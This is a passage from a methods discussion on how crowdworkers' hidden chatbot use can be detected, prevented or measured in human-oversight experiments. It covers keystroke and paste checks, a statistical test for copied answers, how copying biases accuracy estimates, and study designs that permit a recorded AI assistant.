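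Keystroke counts provide firmer evidence, because nobody can type a 300-character answer with 20 key presses. The person might still have dictated the answer or pasted in their own draft. Someone who retypes an AI's answer will pass a simple count, but Xu and Malkin doubt that many people would do this, since retyping a long answer saves little time.

A single copy or paste is weak evidence of AI use, since 31% of participants in the main analysis did one or the other at least once. Tab switching is even less informative. It predicted suspected AI use with 80% accuracy, but a rule flagging nobody would have been 77% accurate. The published accuracy and F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, imply that tab switching identified 24 of the 46 suspected users and wrongly flagged 18 other people.

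In an oversight study that involves web research, honest evaluators have to switch tabs and may well copy a phrase from the question into a search engine. Rules made for surveys would flag many of them for doing this, even though they were following the instructions.

Asking participants whether they used AI is easy but misses many who did. None of the 150 Prolific participants in Xu and Malkin's survey admitted using it, including the five whom the pasting rules flagged. Almog and colleagues got better results with a financial incentive. When they asked 208 people whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, 13 said yes. They then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would label any of their captions as AI-written, and 29 predicted that it would.

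Screen recording could directly show a participant using a chatbot. Xu and Malkin suggest it only as a last resort, because it is intrusive and people can get around it. They did not test it, so they give no error rate.

Even an accurate check can flag mostly honest people if cheating is rare. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that recruited on Prolific, cites a test by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of AI agents passed a video check. If 100 of 10,000 participants were agents, the check would catch 83 of them but also fail 198 people, so only about 30% of those who failed would be agents.

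### When the answer is a click

Most detection methods rely on written answers, but an evaluator in an oversight experiment often gives her verdict with a slider or a button. She can photograph the question with her phone, ask a chatbot which answer is right, and move the slider herself. This leaves no text to classify, no pasting to log and no missing keystrokes to detect. Copying the AI's choice takes no longer than making her own, so the argument that workers won't bother to retype a chatbot's answer doesn't apply.

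This kind of help does happen. In the study by Almog and colleagues, 29 people expected the software to flag their captions, and 13 of them had not pasted anything. Another participant asked ChatGPT what the white umbrella was for in a picture of someone photographing a cupcake, then wrote the caption herself. An evaluator who asked ChatGPT what "consideration" means in contract law would leave just as little trace.

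Prolific's own tools have a similar gap. According to Phelim Bradley, the company's chief executive, one tool checks written answers for AI-generated text, and another checks every question for non-human behaviour. A person who clicks on an answer suggested by an AI system on her phone is unlikely to trigger either.

There is some evidence that people who use AI for writing don't use it for everything. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. The leading chatbots answered this question correctly, so many of the suspected users must have answered it without asking a chatbot. But most of the suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, and a hard legal question gives people more reason to ask for help than an easy check does.

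#### A statistical test for copied choices

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose looking for patterns across many answers. The researcher first asks a popular chatbot the questions the workers answered, then groups the questions by the chatbot's answers. Within each group, she measures how often two workers' answers match on the same question and subtracts how often they match on two different questions.

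For example, suppose the chatbot answers "yes" to a group of questions, and "yes" is right for 70% of them. Two honest workers who are each right 80% of the time will agree on the same question 68% of the time. Each says "yes" to 62% of the questions, so their answers to different questions will match about 53% of the time. Their score is the difference, 15 points. A worker who copies the chatbot always says "yes". Her answer matches an honest worker's 62% of the time whether or not the questions are the same, so her score is zero.

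The method needs no written text and no answer key. But the researchers tested its ability to catch cheats with simulated ones, and it works best against people who copy or guess without combining the chatbot's answers with their own judgement. It also has a particular weakness in oversight research because it can't distinguish deference from copying. An evaluator who honestly accepts all of the overseen model's answers would also score zero if the comparison chatbot gave the same answers.

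Oversight researchers usually have an answer key, so they could also check whether participants share a chatbot's particular mistakes. If someone in a group without AI gets the same ten questions wrong as a popular chatbot and everything else right, she has probably consulted it. This check will become harder as chatbots make fewer mistakes, because someone who copies a perfect chatbot looks the same as an expert. Bowman and colleagues had roughly this problem with their two best participants.

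### What copying does to the results

If a fraction *f* of participants copy an AI, and the rest work honestly, then

measured accuracy = (1 − *f*) × human accuracy + *f* × AI accuracy.

In the Prolific experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people were right 55% of the time before they consulted GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time. If 30% of participants had copied a model that good for their first answers, the result would have been

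0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.61.

The unaided baseline would look six points better than it was, so if the final answers stayed the same, the benefit of consulting the model would look six points smaller.

The effect can be much larger on questions the overseen model gets wrong, which matter most for oversight. Suppose honest evaluators get half of these questions right. Evaluators who copy their answers from that model get all of them wrong, so if 30% do this, measured accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the same 30% instead copy from another model that gets 95% of these questions right, measured accuracy rises to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.635.

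| Share who copy | All copy the overseen model | All copy a model that is 95% right on these questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 9% | 45.5% | 54% |
| 30% | 35% | 63.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 72.5% |

The direction of the bias therefore depends on which AI people use. A researcher who knew that 30% of participants had copied an AI's answers, but not which AI they had used, could not tell whether the measured accuracy was 15 points too low or 13.5 points too high. Different models often make the same mistakes, so a model that answers 95% of questions correctly overall will probably do worse on questions chosen because another model got them wrong.

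Answers copied from an AI misrepresent what some people think in an opinion survey, but they can reverse the conclusion of an oversight experiment, because the experiment is meant to measure whether people can catch an AI's errors. If participants copy from the model they are overseeing, people will look too trusting of it. If they copy from a better model, a company could wrongly conclude that its staff can supervise a model.

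#### Comparing two protocols

Copying distorts a comparison between protocols less if it is equally common in both groups and the copied answers are equally accurate. It then shrinks the measured difference by the share of participants who copy. With 9% copying, a true benefit of eight points would appear as 7.3, and with 30% it would appear as 5.6. Asher and colleagues estimate from simulations that undetected cheating at the rate they found could reduce effects by 10% and increase the required sample by up to 30%.

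If more evaluators copy a chatbot's answers under one protocol than under another, the protocols can appear to differ in accuracy when they don't. Suppose evaluators who do their own work score 70% under both protocols, and the chatbot is right 95% of the time. If 10% of evaluators copy it under one protocol and 20% under the other, the groups will average 72.5% and 75%. A protocol that gives evaluators more to read might lead more of them to copy, just as it might lead more of them to delegate to another person.

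The way researchers grade the work can also affect how often people use AI. Almog and colleagues randomly told people that either ChatGPT or a graduate would judge their captions. Those who expected ChatGPT pasted text into 20.1% of captions, compared with 10.4% for those who expected a person. The researchers report a p-value below 0.0001, but they seem to have treated each caption as independent, even though 26 people who pasted in nearly every round did most of the pasting. A rough comparison of people instead of captions gives a p-value of about 0.03. The effect is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. Researchers who compare AI and human grading of evaluators' explanations should therefore expect more AI use among the evaluators graded by AI.

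#### How screening can favour people who copy

The participants flagged by Asher and colleagues scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. Researchers who select participants for good results may therefore favor those who use AI.

Suppose that 9% of applicants copy, that copying raises their scores by 1.5 standard deviations, and that scores otherwise follow a bell curve. If the researchers invite the top half of applicants, about 16% of those invited will have copied, rising to about 44% if they invite only the top tenth. This example is pessimistic because it uses the largest gap the study found, but it is still a good reason to run screening tasks with the same precautions as the main study, or to select people for something other than their scores.

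### What prevention achieves

Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to prevent AI use among 720 Prolific workers who were summarising abstracts. They combined different requests not to use AI with two obstacles, disabling pasting and showing the text as an image. A direct request combined with an image reduced estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. An indirect request, which told workers to use their own words, reduced it by only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. However, workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstracts' important keywords in their summaries.

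Asking might be enough to stop many people from using AI on short surveys. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, and none triggered the rules, compared with four of 50 without the request. The difference is too small to rule out chance, but asking takes almost no effort and also makes some AI agents refuse.

Disabling pasting has more serious drawbacks. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants. This figure isn't comparable with the 84%, because the researchers could no longer use pasting as evidence. About 14% of responses arrived without keystroke data, possibly because people had switched off the script that blocked pasting. In addition, 29% of responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy. People who would have pasted a chatbot's answer may have given a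 worse one instead.

These obstacles would be even less effective in an oversight study where evaluators answer with a click. Evaluators can still use a chatbot on their phone when the clipboard is blocked, and current chatbots can read an image of the question. A ban on AI tools is also hard to follow when evaluators are allowed to search the web, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their ordinary results. Researchers should at least tell evaluators what to do when a summary appears.

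Workers who still use AI after being asked not to are the hardest to deal with, because they have ignored an explicit instruction and so are also less likely to admit it afterwards. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that strict measures may reduce AI use while making any remaining use harder to detect. A low detection rate after a ban could mean that the ban worked or that workers became more careful to hide their use.

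### Allowing AI and recording its use

Researchers could instead let evaluators use AI and record how they use it. Veselovsky and colleagues argue that AI use is not necessarily cheating, and that its harm depends on whether a study needs unaided human responses. A company checking a model's legal advice would probably let its staff use other AI tools. If so, an experiment that bans them might underestimate how many errors the staff would catch.

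Permission would also remove much of the reason to hide AI use. Researchers could build an assistant into the study, so that they would know its version and could read every conversation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025) used a simple form of this for text labelling. Some annotators saw labels suggested by a language model, and others worked without suggestions as a baseline.

An experiment that gives participants an AI assistant tests whether people and the assistant together can find another AI's errors, rather than whether people can find them using their own judgement and ordinary sources. The right baseline is therefore the assistant working alone. Suppose that unaided people catch 50% of errors, people with the assistant catch 90%, and the assistant alone catches 95%. The assistant seems to help people a great deal, but it would catch more errors without them.

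The assistant's ability also has to match the situation the experiment is meant to represent. Checking an old model with the help of a much newer one is easier than overseeing a model that surpasses every available assistant. Researchers who want to learn about future oversight should therefore give participants an assistant weaker than the overseen model, even though better ones are easy to access online. Some participants will use those better ones, so researchers who allow an assistant still need to detect the use of others.

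Recording can change behaviour too, as Almog found when he made freelancers' reliance on AI visible. Evaluators who know that researchers will read their conversations might ask the assistant fewer questions, or ask them on their phones to avoid being recorded.

Researchers could study several of these questions at once by randomly assigning evaluators to work with no assistant, the overseen model, or a different model. Comparing the last two groups would show whether a second opinion from another model helps more than further conversation with the same one. The group without an assistant would still have to be kept from using outside AI, because secret use would make the permitted assistants look less useful. For that group, it may be worth the inconvenience to adopt Xu and Malkin's suggestion that platforms offer locked-down browsers, like those some universities use for exams. Evaluators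 could search a fixed collection of documents inside the browser, and a short supervised session would keep them from using AI on their phones.
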